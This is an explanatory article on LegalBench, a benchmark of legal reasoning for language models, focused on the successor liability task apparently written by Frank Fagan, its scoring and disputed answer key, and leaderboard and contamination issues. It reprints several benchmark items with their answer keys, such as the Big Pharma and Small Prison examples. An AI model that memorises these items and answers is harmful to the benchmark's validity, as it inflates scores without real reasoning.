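# Frank Fagan's contribution to LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning in language models

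## What LegalBench is and how it was built

LegalBench is a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning for language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to instructions. A group of 40 lawyers, legal scholars and computer scientists released it on 23 August 2023. The lead author is Neel Guha, who works in both law and computer science at Stanford University. Frank Fagan, a professor of corporate law at South Texas College of Law Houston, is also one of the 40. One of the tests, on when the buyer of a company's assets inherits its debts, is based on his earlier scholarship. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) described the collection and its first results in *LegalBench*, and later that year presented a peer-reviewed version at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

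### Why the authors wanted a new benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. LegalBench has 162 tests, called tasks, each with its own instruction, examples and scoring. A task consists of pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The project's home page, *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, gives hearsay as an example. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made out of court that someone offers in court to prove that the statement is true. The input describes a piece of evidence, and the output is "yes" or "no", depending on whether the evidence is hearsay. The smallest tasks have 50 pairs, and the average task has 563.

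Each LegalBench prompt, the text given to the model, contains an instruction, up to eight solved examples and a new question. Large language models can learn many tasks this way without further training, and Guha and colleagues argue that this ability was what had excited lawyers about them. Most earlier legal benchmarks did not measure it because researchers had built them for older models, which had to be trained on many labelled examples of a task before being tested on it. Labelled legal examples are expensive. CUAD, a collection of 500 contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. A test that needs only a handful of solved examples avoids most of that expense, so its makers can cover more kinds of legal work.

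The other common measure was the professional exam, especially the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Guha and colleagues object that such exams do not always resemble the work lawyers would use a language model for. The LegalBench page for contributors also excludes the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, as a source of tasks, on the ground that it tests general logic and reading comprehension and requires no legal reasoning.

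Their last complaint is that earlier benchmarks called almost any task involving legal text "legal reasoning", whereas lawyers use the term for several distinct skills that require different knowledge. A single score for "legal reasoning" is therefore hard for a lawyer to interpret. If a model recited a rule perfectly but applied it badly, the score would not show which skill it lacked.

### IRAC and the six kinds of reasoning

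To separate the skills, the authors turned to a scheme that American law students learn early. IRAC stands for Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion, the four steps of analysing a legal problem. Guha and colleagues explain it with an invented lawsuit. Amy sues BusinessMart, a large manufacturer, in federal court. She relies on "diversity jurisdiction", the power of federal courts to hear cases between citizens of different states, so the court has to work out where BusinessMart has its principal place of business. The company sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A lawyer would proceed as follows:

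1. **Issue.** The lawyer identifies the question that the facts raise: where is BusinessMart's principal place of business?
2. **Rule.** The lawyer recalls the relevant law. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities.
3. **Application.** The lawyer connects the rule to the facts. The chief executive and the board are high-level officers, and they sit and work in California. The sales in Texas and the factory in Florida have no bearing on this rule.
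4. **Conclusion.** BusinessMart's principal place of business is California.

LegalBench has a type of task for each of these steps. Two more types test reading legal documents and following legal arguments, skills that lawyers need but that do not fit neatly into IRAC.

| Kind of reasoning | What the model must do | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Decide whether a set of facts raises a certain legal question or concerns a certain area of law | 17 |
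| Rule-recall | State a legal rule, or answer a question about what the law of some place permits | 5 |
| Rule-application | Explain how a given rule leads from the facts to the outcome | 12, shared with rule-conclusion |
| Rule-conclusion | State the legal outcome of given facts under a given rule | 12, shared with rule-application |
| Interpretation | Read a legal text and classify it, or answer a question about it | 118 |
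| Rhetorical-understanding | Recognise what a piece of legal argument does, for example whether a sentence defines a term | 10 |

These figures come from the paper's task-by-task account and add up to 162, counting each shared task once. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives slightly different figures that do not add up to 162.

Nearly all the issue-spotting tasks use posts from an online forum where people ask for legal advice. In one post, someone who lives on support from social services wonders why they were asked for a year of bank information. The model has to decide whether the post concerns public benefits, and the right answer is yes. In one rule-recall question, the model has to name the four requirements for certifying a class action under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy).

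Rule-conclusion and rule-application use the same questions but require different outputs from the model. One of the 12 shared tasks is about which law governs a contract. The rule, given in the prompt, is that the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of statute law, covers sales of movable goods, while the common law covers contracts for services and real estate. In one question, Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. For rule-conclusion, the model only has to give the right answer, the Code. For rule-application, it must also explain its answer, and a person with legal training grades the explanation twice.

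The first grade is for correctness. An explanation fails if it misstates the rule, the facts or the outcome, or if it contains an error of logic or arithmetic. The second grade is for analysis, meaning the inferences that connect the facts to the rule. For example, a model might write that the Code governs Alice's contract because the Code governs all goods. This passes on correctness because nothing in it is false, but it fails on analysis because it omits the necessary inference that a bike is a good. Graders use an answer guide, published with the benchmark, that lists the inferences each question requires. The successor liability task, which draws on Fagan's work, is also among the 12.

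As the table shows, interpretation makes up nearly three quarters of the collection, including 38 tasks on types of contract clause and 34 on merger agreements. Guha and colleagues attribute this to how common such documents are and the commercial value of reading them. An average over all 162 tasks would mostly reflect how well a model reads business documents, and the authors instead report their results by kind of reasoning. Each task tests one kind of reasoning separately, whereas a student in a law exam has to apply all four steps to a single set of facts.

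### From 44 tasks to 162

The project began with a short paper by four Stanford researchers, dated 14 September 2022. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) presented 44 trial tasks and invited lawyers and computer scientists to add more. The trial set was narrow for its size, since 32 of the tasks came from the CUAD contracts and six were variations on diversity jurisdiction. They already sorted the tasks by IRAC, with a single category, "classification", for everything that fell outside it. They acknowledged that sorting tasks by type can be difficult and that opinions may differ. They first treated the question of whether a statute lets private individuals sue as rule application, but by 2023 they had moved it to interpretation.

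The organisers kept the trial tasks small so that any legal professional could design a new one in a matter of hours. The 2023 paper dates the open call for tasks to August 2022, while the project's LegalBench news page gives 3 September. The organisers publicised the call through mailing lists and conferences on computational law.

In the 2022 paper, the organisers said they hoped to write up the finished benchmark with everyone who supplied a task. Under the LegalBench guide for contributors, as it stood in June 2023, anyone who submitted a task before 30 April 2023 would be invited to join the paper as a co-author, provided that the task had at least 50 samples and each sample was under 2,000 words. (Most models of the time could not take in long documents.) A submission consisted of the questions with their correct answers and a description of the task, including the type of reasoning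 it tested and how the contributor had collected or created the data. Contributors could also supply a prompt, and the organisers would write one if they did not.

In March 2023 the organisers stopped taking submissions through GitHub, a public code-sharing website, and reduced the data shown there to a small sample of each task. Developers train language models on text from the public web, and a model trained on a test's answers can score well without reasoning.

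The finished tasks draw on 36 separate bodies of data, of three sorts:

- **Published datasets.** The organisers often reworked these heavily. The makers of CUAD, for instance, had designed it to test whether a program could find particular clauses in a long contract. LegalBench presents one clause at a time, and the model says whether it is of a certain type.
- **Unpublished data from legal research.** Legal scholars sometimes read through hundreds of documents and label each one by hand in order to study a question statistically, and many never release the labels. Guha and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Adam Chilton and Galit Sarfaty, both co-authors of LegalBench, on what companies disclose about their supply chains.
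- **New tasks.** Contributors wrote these specially. The hearsay questions are an early example, which the Stanford group composed by hand for the 2022 trial.

The organisers checked each submission for legal correctness and for its validity as a test. Guha and colleagues emphasise tasks that legal professionals designed and made by hand, but their list of sources attributes 101 of the 162 tasks to previously published datasets. Legal experts had labelled some of those datasets too, including CUAD, but for other purposes. The work that lawyers did for LegalBench, or first released through it, is in the other 61 tasks, which include successor liability.

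The paper describes its authors as the people who contributed tasks, so a name on the list is good evidence that the person supplied material for the benchmark. The list does not show which task the person contributed, or whether they helped to run the models or analyse the results.

### Scoring and balanced accuracy

Of the 162 tasks, 112 offer the model just two possible answers. For these, and for other tasks with a fixed set of answers, a computer checks whether the model's output matches the right one. Simple accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, can mislead here, because in some tasks one answer is far more common than the other. LegalBench uses balanced accuracy instead. This is the average of a model's accuracy on each possible answer:

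balanced accuracy = (share of true "yes" cases answered correctly + share of true "no" cases answered correctly) ÷ 2

In an invented task, 10 of 100 contract clauses give one party a right to inspect the other's books. A model that always answers "no" has a simple accuracy of 90%, although it finds none of the inspection clauses. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 0% on the "yes" cases and 100% on the "no" cases, which is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. A second model recognises 7 of the 10 inspection clauses and correctly rejects 81 of the 90 others. Its simple accuracy is 88%, slightly lower than the first model's, but its balanced accuracy is the average of 70% and 90%, or 80%, so the more useful model scores higher on this measure. For a task with five possible answers, balanced accuracy averages over all five, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 20%.

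In a few tasks, including successor liability, a question can have several right answers. These tasks use a different measure, F1, which falls when a model gives a wrong answer or misses a right one.

### What the project set out to do

The authors had aims in law as well as computing, including a common vocabulary for lawyers and engineers. If an engineer reports that a model does well at issue-spotting and badly at rule-application, a lawyer can understand the result and judge whether the weakness matters for the job at hand. For engineers without legal training, each task's documentation explains its legal significance and how to perform it.

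Another aim was to give lawyers a leading part in the testing. Guha and colleagues reason that lawyers should help decide what counts as a good answer, because they will have to supervise these systems and choose where to use them. The organisers therefore let contributors choose their subjects. They asked for tasks that were either "interesting", meaning they tested a form of reasoning worth measuring, or "useful", meaning they matched a realistic use of the technology.

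Guha and colleagues expressly take no position on whether machines should replace lawyers. In 2022 they wrote that they were testing abilities that might "augment, educate, or assist attorneys, not replace them". They omit those words from the matching passage of the 2023 paper, which is more neutral. Their stated purpose there is to give the people affected better evidence about what the models can do, and to leave the judgement to them. That neutrality is hard to maintain in practice, since a high score on reading contracts invites a comparison with the people who now read them for a living. Guha and colleagues warn against treating their work as an endorsement of automation in the legal industry, and against using LegalBench scores as the sole justification for deploying a system. They write that anyone who wants to use a model in legal work should first test it on data from that work.

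## Fagan's part: the successor liability task

Frank Fagan is the fifteenth of LegalBench's 40 authors. The names after the first four are almost exactly in alphabetical order by first name, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. He is the only listed author from South Texas College of Law Houston.

Fagan's post at South Texas began in autumn 2022, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, which lists two courses there, Corporations and Corporate Finance. His first degree, from Grove City College in 1999, was in computers. He worked in corporate finance until 2004, first at JP Morgan Securities. He received a joint doctorate in law and economics from Rotterdam and Bologna in 2011 and an American law degree from the University of Pittsburgh in 2013. He later worked as a lawyer at the US Department of Labor and taught at EDHEC, a French business school, where he was also scientific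 director of the Augmented Law Institute.

Several of Fagan's publications concern computers and law, including *Waiving Good Faith: A Natural Language Processing Approach* (2020) and *The Un-Modeled World: Law and the Limits of Machine Learning* (2022). His CV also lists a forthcoming article on language models, *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law*, in the *Tennessee Law Review*. LegalBench appears in the CV only once, as the joint paper. The views on language models in that paper are shared by all 40 authors, and nothing in it is attributed to Fagan alone.

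### The evidence that Fagan wrote the task

Guha and colleagues do not name the author of the successor liability task. The project's home page lists contributors without matching them to tasks, and its task index, *Task organization*, does not mention contributors. The paper's entry on successor liability also does not explain how the questions were made, although entries for other tasks, such as the one on securities complaints, do.

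Fagan's authorship of the task is therefore an inference, but several facts support it. As one of the paper's authors, he presumably contributed at least one task. The entry on successor liability cites only his article *From Policy Confusion to Doctrinal Clarity: Successor Liability from the Perspective of Big Data*, which is his only work in the paper's bibliography. According to the entry, American law students usually learn the doctrine in a course on corporate law, and sometimes in an advanced course on corporate finance or mergers. Fagan teaches corporate law and corporate finance.

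Another contributor could have written the task and cited Fagan as an authority, but this is less likely because it would leave Fagan's contribution unexplained.

The article appeared in the *Virginia Law & Business Review*. Its date is given as 2015 in the CV and 2014 in the LegalBench paper. The LegalBench entry cites it for the point that the exceptions to the general rule overlap, so different courts may apply different doctrines to identical facts and still reach the same policy. This matters for the task because the model must name the doctrine.

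### The general rule and its four exceptions

A company can take over another's business by buying its shares, in which case it acquires the company itself, including its debts. It can instead buy the assets listed in a contract, such as factories, patents or inventory, and the debts then normally stay with the seller. In *Successor Liability*, Matheson (2011) counts this among the advantages of an asset sale and notes that General Motors and Chrysler used such sales in their bankruptcies after the financial crisis.

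The rule affects what buyers will pay. In Matheson's example, a buyer who would pay $9,500 for a used car might offer only $500 on learning that the seller's loan came with it. But a company that has sold everything and dissolved cannot pay the people it injured. Courts therefore have to weigh a remedy for those people against certainty for buyers, mostly case by case, under the law of each state.

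Successor liability is the set of exceptions under which the buyer does have to pay. It applies to a buyer of all, or substantially all, of the seller's assets. The LegalBench entry gives four exceptions:

- **Express agreement.** The buyer agrees to take on the liabilities. Lawsuits are rare when the contract clearly provides for this, but courts sometimes find an implied agreement where the contract has no such clause.
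- **Fraudulent conveyance.** The seller intends to escape liability through the sale, or knows that the sale will have that effect.
- **De facto merger.** The transaction is a merger in substance, although the parties have called it a sale of assets.
- **Mere continuation.** The buyer is in effect the same company as the seller.

Courts look at four factors to decide whether there is a de facto merger: whether the seller's owners become owners of the buyer; whether the seller stops trading and dissolves as soon as possible; whether the buyer takes on the liabilities needed to keep the business running without interruption; and whether management, staff, premises, assets and operations stay the same. Some states require all four, while others look at the substance of the deal as a whole.

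Mere continuation typically requires that only one company remains after the sale, and that the two companies overlap in stock, stockholders and directors. It has two broader variants. Under one, "continuity of enterprise", the court asks whether the business has continued, even if its owners have changed. It considers eight factors: whether the business has the same employees, supervisors, production facilities, product and name; whether there is continuity of assets and operations; and whether the buyer presents itself as the old business.

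The other variant, the "product line" exception, covers a buyer that keeps making the seller's products. It comes from *Ray v. Alad*, a 1977 California case. In the opinion, which Lumen Learning reproduces, the court reasons that the cost of an injury may overwhelm the injured person, while a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public.

### The task and its two Big Pharma examples

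The model reads a short account of a sale and must recognise that the sale raises a question of successor liability. It must then name every exception that applies. It does not have to distinguish the two variants of mere continuation from the ordinary form.

The paper prints four examples, two of which are nearly identical. In both, a company called Big Pharma buys substantially all the assets of DW I, the maker of a drug that regulates oxygen in the blood. DW I then dissolves, and past users sue Big Pharma over harm they say the drug caused. The only difference is whether DW I's shareholders own stock in Big Pharma after the sale.

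| De facto merger factor | Version with shared owners | Version without shared owners |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of ownership | DW I's shareholders hold a stake in Big Pharma equivalent to their old one | DW I's shareholders own no stock in Big Pharma |
| Seller stops trading and dissolves | DW I dissolves | DW I dissolves |
| Buyer assumes the necessary liabilities | Big Pharma assumes only those needed for continuing operations | Big Pharma assumes only those needed for continuing operations |
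| Continuity of management, staff and operations | Management overlaps in part; 70% of the workforce stays | Management overlaps in part; 70% of the workforce stays |
| **Correct answer** | **De facto merger, mere continuation** | **Mere continuation** |

The pair is well designed because a model that has only learned to associate dissolved companies and retained staff with "de facto merger" will give the same answer to both versions. To get both right, it has to detect the one changed sentence and connect it to the right part of the rule.

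The other two examples concern Small Prison, which sells a substantial amount of its assets to Large Incarceration Services and later loses discrimination lawsuits. In one, the buyer expressly assumes liability for Small's prison services, so the answer is express agreement. In the other, the contract disclaims liability for a discrimination claim, and Small's owners make the sale because they fear the lawsuit will bankrupt the company. The answer key lists fraudulent conveyance and mere continuation for that example.

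### How F1 treats a partly correct answer

Guha and colleagues score this task with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the exceptions named by the model that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct exceptions that the model names.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose that a model reads the version with shared owners and answers only "mere continuation". Everything it named is correct, so its precision is 1. It named one of the two correct exceptions, so its recall is 0.5. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. Other answers to the same question would score as follows:

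| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De facto merger, mere continuation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mere continuation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Mere continuation, express agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four exceptions | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

A model can overlook the changed fact and still get a high F1 score. If it answers "de facto merger, mere continuation" to both Big Pharma versions, it scores 1 on the version with shared owners and 0.67 on the version without, for an average of 0.83. A model that names all four exceptions every time does worse, because its score falls to 0.4 on the version without shared owners.

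The public scoring code may not use F1 for this task. In *fix*, a proposed correction to the code, the user KensingtonOscupant reports that the program scores the task by balanced accuracy. The code contains an F1 calculation for successor liability, but the task is also on a list of tasks to score by exact match. The program checks that list first, so it never reaches the F1 calculation. Under exact match, a model that names only one of two correct exceptions scores zero for that question, whereas F1 would give it 0.67. Two published scores for this task are comparable only if both research teams used the same measure.

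### Is the answer key right?

The answer key's answer to the version without shared owners, mere continuation, is open to challenge. The entry describes mere continuation as typically requiring an overlap of stock and stockholders, but in this version DW I's shareholders own nothing in Big Pharma.

Several courts would disagree with the answer key. The law firm Stinson, which won *New Nello Operating Co. v. CompressAir* (2021), reports that the Indiana Supreme Court required continuity of ownership in that case for both de facto merger and continuation. Illinois courts have consistently required identity of ownership too, according to Masuda Funai's *Another Illinois Case Decides When an Asset Purchaser Is Responsible for Liabilities*. They ask whether the seller's corporate entity has continued, not just its business. West's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* explains that Texas,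 where Fagan teaches, has abolished both mere continuation and de facto merger by statute. In these states a lawyer could well answer that no exception applies, which would earn an F1 of zero.

The best defence of the key is that "typically" allows exceptions, and that the entry describes broader variants which the model need not tell apart. On this reading, "mere continuation" also covers continuity of enterprise, which fits the facts fairly well. Four of the eight factors have some support: Big Pharma keeps most of the workforce and some of the managers, it owns substantially all the old assets, and the contract anticipates continuing operations. The facts don't cover the other four factors, which are the production facilities, the product, the name, and how Big Pharma presents itself.

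Few courts accept the variants, which weakens this defence. According to a 2003–04 Alaska Legislature file, the vast majority of courts that had considered continuity of enterprise had rejected it, as had the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The product line exception had gained some acceptance in only seven states, according to *Product Line Liability Just Doesn't Fly* (2017). It is also unclear whether the exception would apply here, because the facts do not show that Big Pharma still makes the drug.

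The answer key has better support in New York law. West reports that mere continuation does not require continuity of ownership there. In *Avamer 57 Fee LLC v. Hunter Boot USA LLC*, two separate buyers acquired a boot company's assets but did not take over its lease. The landlord sued them for the unpaid rent. The trial court dismissed the complaint, but an appeal court let the case proceed on a theory of mere continuation.

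Removing de facto merger from the answer also depends on a choice between rules. It is correct where courts require continuity of ownership, as the Superior Court did when it applied the same four factors as LegalBench in a case that Kelley and Milliron describe. In a state that does not require every factor, a court could find a de facto merger on the remaining three. Under the answer key, shared ownership is therefore necessary for de facto merger but not for mere continuation. A court could hold both positions, but none of the four printed examples names a state whose courts do.

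Practising lawyers try not to depend on this kind of prediction. In *Successor Liability in Asset Acquisition Transactions*, a memorandum for lawyers who advise on such deals, Lawrence proposes a way to limit the risk without guessing which state's law will govern or how a court will weigh the factors.

The entry suggests another defence. The "common thread" in the exceptions for fraudulent conveyance, de facto merger and mere continuation is that the buyer paid too little for the assets to cover the liabilities that came with them. If that is the real test, the precise label matters less. Some cases do depend partly on price. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) discusses *WRK Rarities v. United States* (2016), in which the buyer made no attempt to offer adequate payment and kept nearly everything of the seller's except its corporate form.

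But neither Big Pharma example gives a price, so a model can't tell whether Big Pharma paid the full value of DW I's assets. If it did, the common thread is missing and the case for liability is weaker. DW I's dissolution leaves the injured users with no one else to sue, but it is not evidence that Big Pharma underpaid.

The common thread does help to explain the Small Prison example in which the owners fear bankruptcy. The facts there clearly support fraudulent conveyance, but they include nothing about shared owners, directors, staff or products, so it is puzzling under any of the tests in the entry that the key adds mere continuation. The addition makes more sense if the two exceptions are aimed at the same conduct. In Masuda Funai's account, the Illinois court came close to treating them as one, reasoning that a company that escapes its debts "by merely changing hats" commits something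 like fraud.

If the exceptions overlap as much as the entry suggests, two competent lawyers could agree that the buyer is liable but disagree about which exception applies. The task gives credit only for naming the exception. A low score could therefore mean that a model cannot apply the doctrine, or that it applied a different version from the one in the answer key. A lawyer would have to read the model's explanation to tell which.

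## How well LegalBench measures legal ability

Vals AI, a company that tests language models on professional work, keeps a public leaderboard for LegalBench. On 1 October 2026 it covered 149 models. Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51%) and Gemini 4 Argon (88.30%). The thirtieth model, Grok 4.3, scored 84.46%. The leaderboard did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

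### What the current scores can tell apart

Guha and colleagues also tested language models for their 2023 paper, but their results are not directly comparable with these figures. They reported each kind of reasoning separately, scored most tasks by balanced accuracy, and relied on a person with legal training to grade the explanations. Vals AI publishes one overall accuracy figure, which depends on how much weight each task gets. Older models on the same leaderboard make a fairer comparison. GPT-3.5 scores 64.37% and GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, scores 80.46%, so the best result has risen by about eight points since then.

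Only about four points separate first place from thirtieth, and Vals AI itself calls the test "largely saturated" as a single overall score. Chance accounts for some of the small gaps. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, its score on a task of 50 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, more than the gap between first and thirtieth. Averaging over many tasks shrinks the error, but even over the entire collection of about 91,000 questions it would be roughly 0.1 points, twice the gap between the top two models. The leaderboard can show that a model is far behind the leaders, but it gives a law firm no reason to prefer Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1.

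Some models' rankings probably have little to do with their legal ability. Command R scores 32.97%, although most of the tasks offer only two answers and random guessing would get about half of those right. The most likely explanation is that the model often answered in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scores 67.32%, 13 points below DeepSeek V3. The order is reversed on SARA, a set of tax-law questions that supplied two of LegalBench's tasks. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which R1 answers 91.79% of SARA's yes/no questions correctly and V3 answers 83.09%. Two tasks are too few to show which model is better at legal reasoning, but they are a reason to doubt that R1 is worse.

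The separate scores for each kind of reasoning are more informative. According to Vals AI, the best models reach about 92% on issue-spotting and on stating legal outcomes, while none exceeds 84% on recognising what a piece of legal argument does. These results are more encouraging for someone who wants a model to sort enquiries by area of law than for someone who wants help analysing judicial opinions.

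The leaderboard has no human score for comparison. A separate study, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, gave the same 200 questions on American legal research to four AI products and a control group of lawyers. The products' average was higher than the lawyers' on three quarters of the questions. The study tested finished products on research questions, so it does not show how lawyers would score on LegalBench.

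### Use in other tests and in training

Other researchers have added LegalBench to larger collections of tests. The project's own list of users, reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, includes Vals AI and HELM Lite, a suite that a Stanford research centre uses to compare general-purpose models.

Developers also use LegalBench to check that new training has not damaged a model's existing knowledge. Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long horizon legal work* describes how Fireworks and Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, trained the model Kimi K3 on long legal assignments. The resulting model, Tenet, completed nearly twice as many of those assignments as Kimi K3 and did so without losing performance on LegalBench. This suggests that the two kinds of test measure partly separate abilities, although Kimi K3 already scored 86.21% on the Vals leaderboard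 for LegalBench and had little room to improve.

A saturated test can still help detect changes in a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI testing fails, makes the general point that a benchmark may respond usefully to such changes even if it is a poor measure of a broad ability. If a model's LegalBench score fell by ten points after training, its developers would want to know why, whatever they thought of the test as a measure of legal ability.

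### What the tasks leave out

Guha and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench leans towards American law, and hope later contributors will add tasks from other jurisdictions. They also describe their six kinds of reasoning as a partial list. All the tasks are in English, and many concern contracts.

The format excludes some legal work too. The texts are short and each question has a fixed correct output, which suits classifying a contract clause better than resolving a dispute in which both sides have a reasonable argument. Guha and colleagues note that applying a rule can involve comparing the dispute with earlier cases and arguing from the similarities and differences. In the 12 rule-application tasks, the model receives a rule and explains what follows from it. A model could do well on all 12 without having to decide which of two conflicting precedents is closer to the facts.

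A review of 445 papers on benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using material that is easy to obtain. LegalBench is open to the same criticism because its contributors chose their own subjects and most of its tasks rework existing datasets. Its balance of subjects therefore reflects the available data and the contributors' interests. Nobody has a complete list of legal tasks from which to draw a fair sample. The organisers could defend their approach on those grounds, but the lack of a list is also a reason not to read 88% as a share of legal work.

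The scoring has also drawn criticism. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey of the field, credits LegalBench as one of the first systematic attempts to break legal reasoning into parts, but finds its measures "relatively lightweight" for complex reasoning, especially where the model has to write an answer. The original design partly meets this objection because trained graders check the models' explanations. But LegalBench's scoring code covers neither the rule-application tasks nor Rule QA, a set of open questions about legal rules. A team that runs only the code therefore does not measure whether a model can explain its conclusions.

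Another objection concerns legal authority, the statute or case that supports an answer. A model may reach the right result but cite the wrong statute, or the reverse. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) argues that legal benchmarks which check only the answer miss both kinds of mismatch. Lawyers need the right citation as well as the right result, because a court will want to know the basis for the answer.

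### Disputed answers and exposure in training

Vals AI published a Rule QA question that shows how grading against a fixed answer can mislead. The question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice that someone is being sued. One model gave Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, as the main source, and mentioned Rule 4 as the rule for serving a summons and complaint. Vals AI marked this answer incorrect but concedes that the question is tricky, because both rules deal with notice and the wording only implies that the first notice is meant. A lawyer asked this by a colleague would probably ask which notice they meant.

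Questions like this, and the doubts about the successor liability answer key, limit how high a score can be. If a few per cent of the expected answers are wrong or debatable, a perfect lawyer would score below 100%, and some of the leading models' remaining errors may not be errors. The number of such answers is unknown. Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind the project's website, keeps a list of changes to LegalBench. As of May 2026, it recorded no corrections after version 1.

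Scores could instead be too high if models saw the test data in training. The organisers hid most of the data during development but published it with version 1 in August 2023, so developers have had more than three years to collect it from the web, deliberately or not. Many tasks use datasets that were public even earlier.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues looked for signs of exposure to SARA, which dates from 2020. Their method is a multiple-choice quiz about wording, in two rounds:

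1. A language model rewrites a SARA question in four ways that keep its meaning. The model under test sees the four versions, plus "none of the above", and has to pick the one that matches the dataset. The original is absent, so the choices reveal only which positions in the list the model tends to avoid.
2. The researchers replace one of the rewritten versions with the original, in a position that the model avoids. If the model now chooses that position much more often, it has probably seen the original wording before.

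They measure the difference with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for choices the model would have made anyway:

kappa = (observed rate − expected rate) ÷ (1 − expected rate)

If a model chose a certain position 15% of the time in the first round and 60% of the time once the original was placed there, kappa would be (0.60 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0.15), or about 0.53. A value of 0 would mean no sign of recognition, and 1 would mean the model picked the original every time.

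Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that exposure partly inflates the models' results on SARA. They also wrote new versions of the questions by changing the amounts of money in the cases or the thresholds in the statutes, and used a computer program to work out the new answers. Memorising the old answers would not help a model with these versions, and they found that the models' performance was unstable under such changes.

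This is good evidence that the problem is real for the dataset behind two LegalBench tasks, but weaker evidence about the other 160, some of which lawyers wrote for the benchmark. A model may also recognise a question's wording without remembering its answer. Still, a rise of a point or two on a public test is hard to attribute to better legal reasoning when the test may have been in the training data.

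### What newer tests measure

Several tests from 2026 cover more of the work of a legal task than LegalBench does. Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) group LegalBench with tests of "short-horizon reasoning", such as reading a contract and answering a question about it. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) draws the same contrast between such tests and LAB. In November, Sehwag (2026) presented SG-LegalClarify, a test of Singapore law by Scale AI and a Singapore government agency, in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*. The same month, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reported on a test by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures of AI help for people with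 civil legal problems.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | A short text and a question | Give the answer, and in 12 tasks explain it | 88.56% accuracy |
| LAB | A brief instruction and a client's files | Produce a finished legal document | 27.08% of tasks with every criterion met |
| SG-LegalClarify | A legal question, often with facts missing | Ask for the missing facts, then answer | 69.8% of mandatory criteria, or 77.8% with web search |
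| Civil legal help | A conversation with a simulated person | Explain the law and say where to get help | 76.37% overall |

LAB has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice. The instructions average about 50 words and read like a request from a partner to a junior lawyer. In one task, an invented company is for sale at $458 million, and the model must find which of its contracts a change of owner would affect. The model gets a folder containing eight important contracts and other papers that may not matter. It must write a memorandum that assesses the risk in each contract and recommends what to do. The grading guide for this task lists 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues planted in the files, and the model passes only if it meets all of them. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks is incomplete, since a missed risk could change the terms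 of the deal or come to light after the deal closes.

The LAB result in the table comes from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a run of 120 unpublished tasks dated 19 November. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.08%, taking an average of 29 minutes per task, compared with about 13 seconds for a LegalBench question. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) had reported a best result of 14.2%, and 13 of its 28 models passed no tasks. The rise is not a clean measure of progress, because the two companies used different software and different AI judges. Harvey also removed 17 criteria before the November run because no answer could have met them. Since a model must meet every criterion to pass a task, those 17 could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass.

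LegalBench gives the model all the facts, whereas SG-LegalClarify tests how it handles missing ones. Qualified lawyers wrote 1,100 questions on Singapore law and left necessary information out of 760 of them. Each of the 760 also has a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. In Sehwag's example, someone caught speeding asks what penalty they face. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points, and the model can ask a simulated user for these facts.

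Without web search, the 19 models asked no questions in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. They also asked needless questions in about 28% of the scenarios with no missing facts, so making them ask more often would not by itself solve the problem. A model with web search reached the right conclusion only 55.6% of the time even when it had asked for every missing fact.

The grading follows the four steps of IRAC, and the models were particularly weak at recalling the rule. With web search, they met only 56.5% of the criteria for that step. LegalBench has just five rule-recall tasks, and its rule-conclusion tasks supply the rule, so models can skip the hardest step. This may explain part of the difference between the two tests. Another possible cause is the use of Singapore's law, since models were probably trained on much more text about American law.

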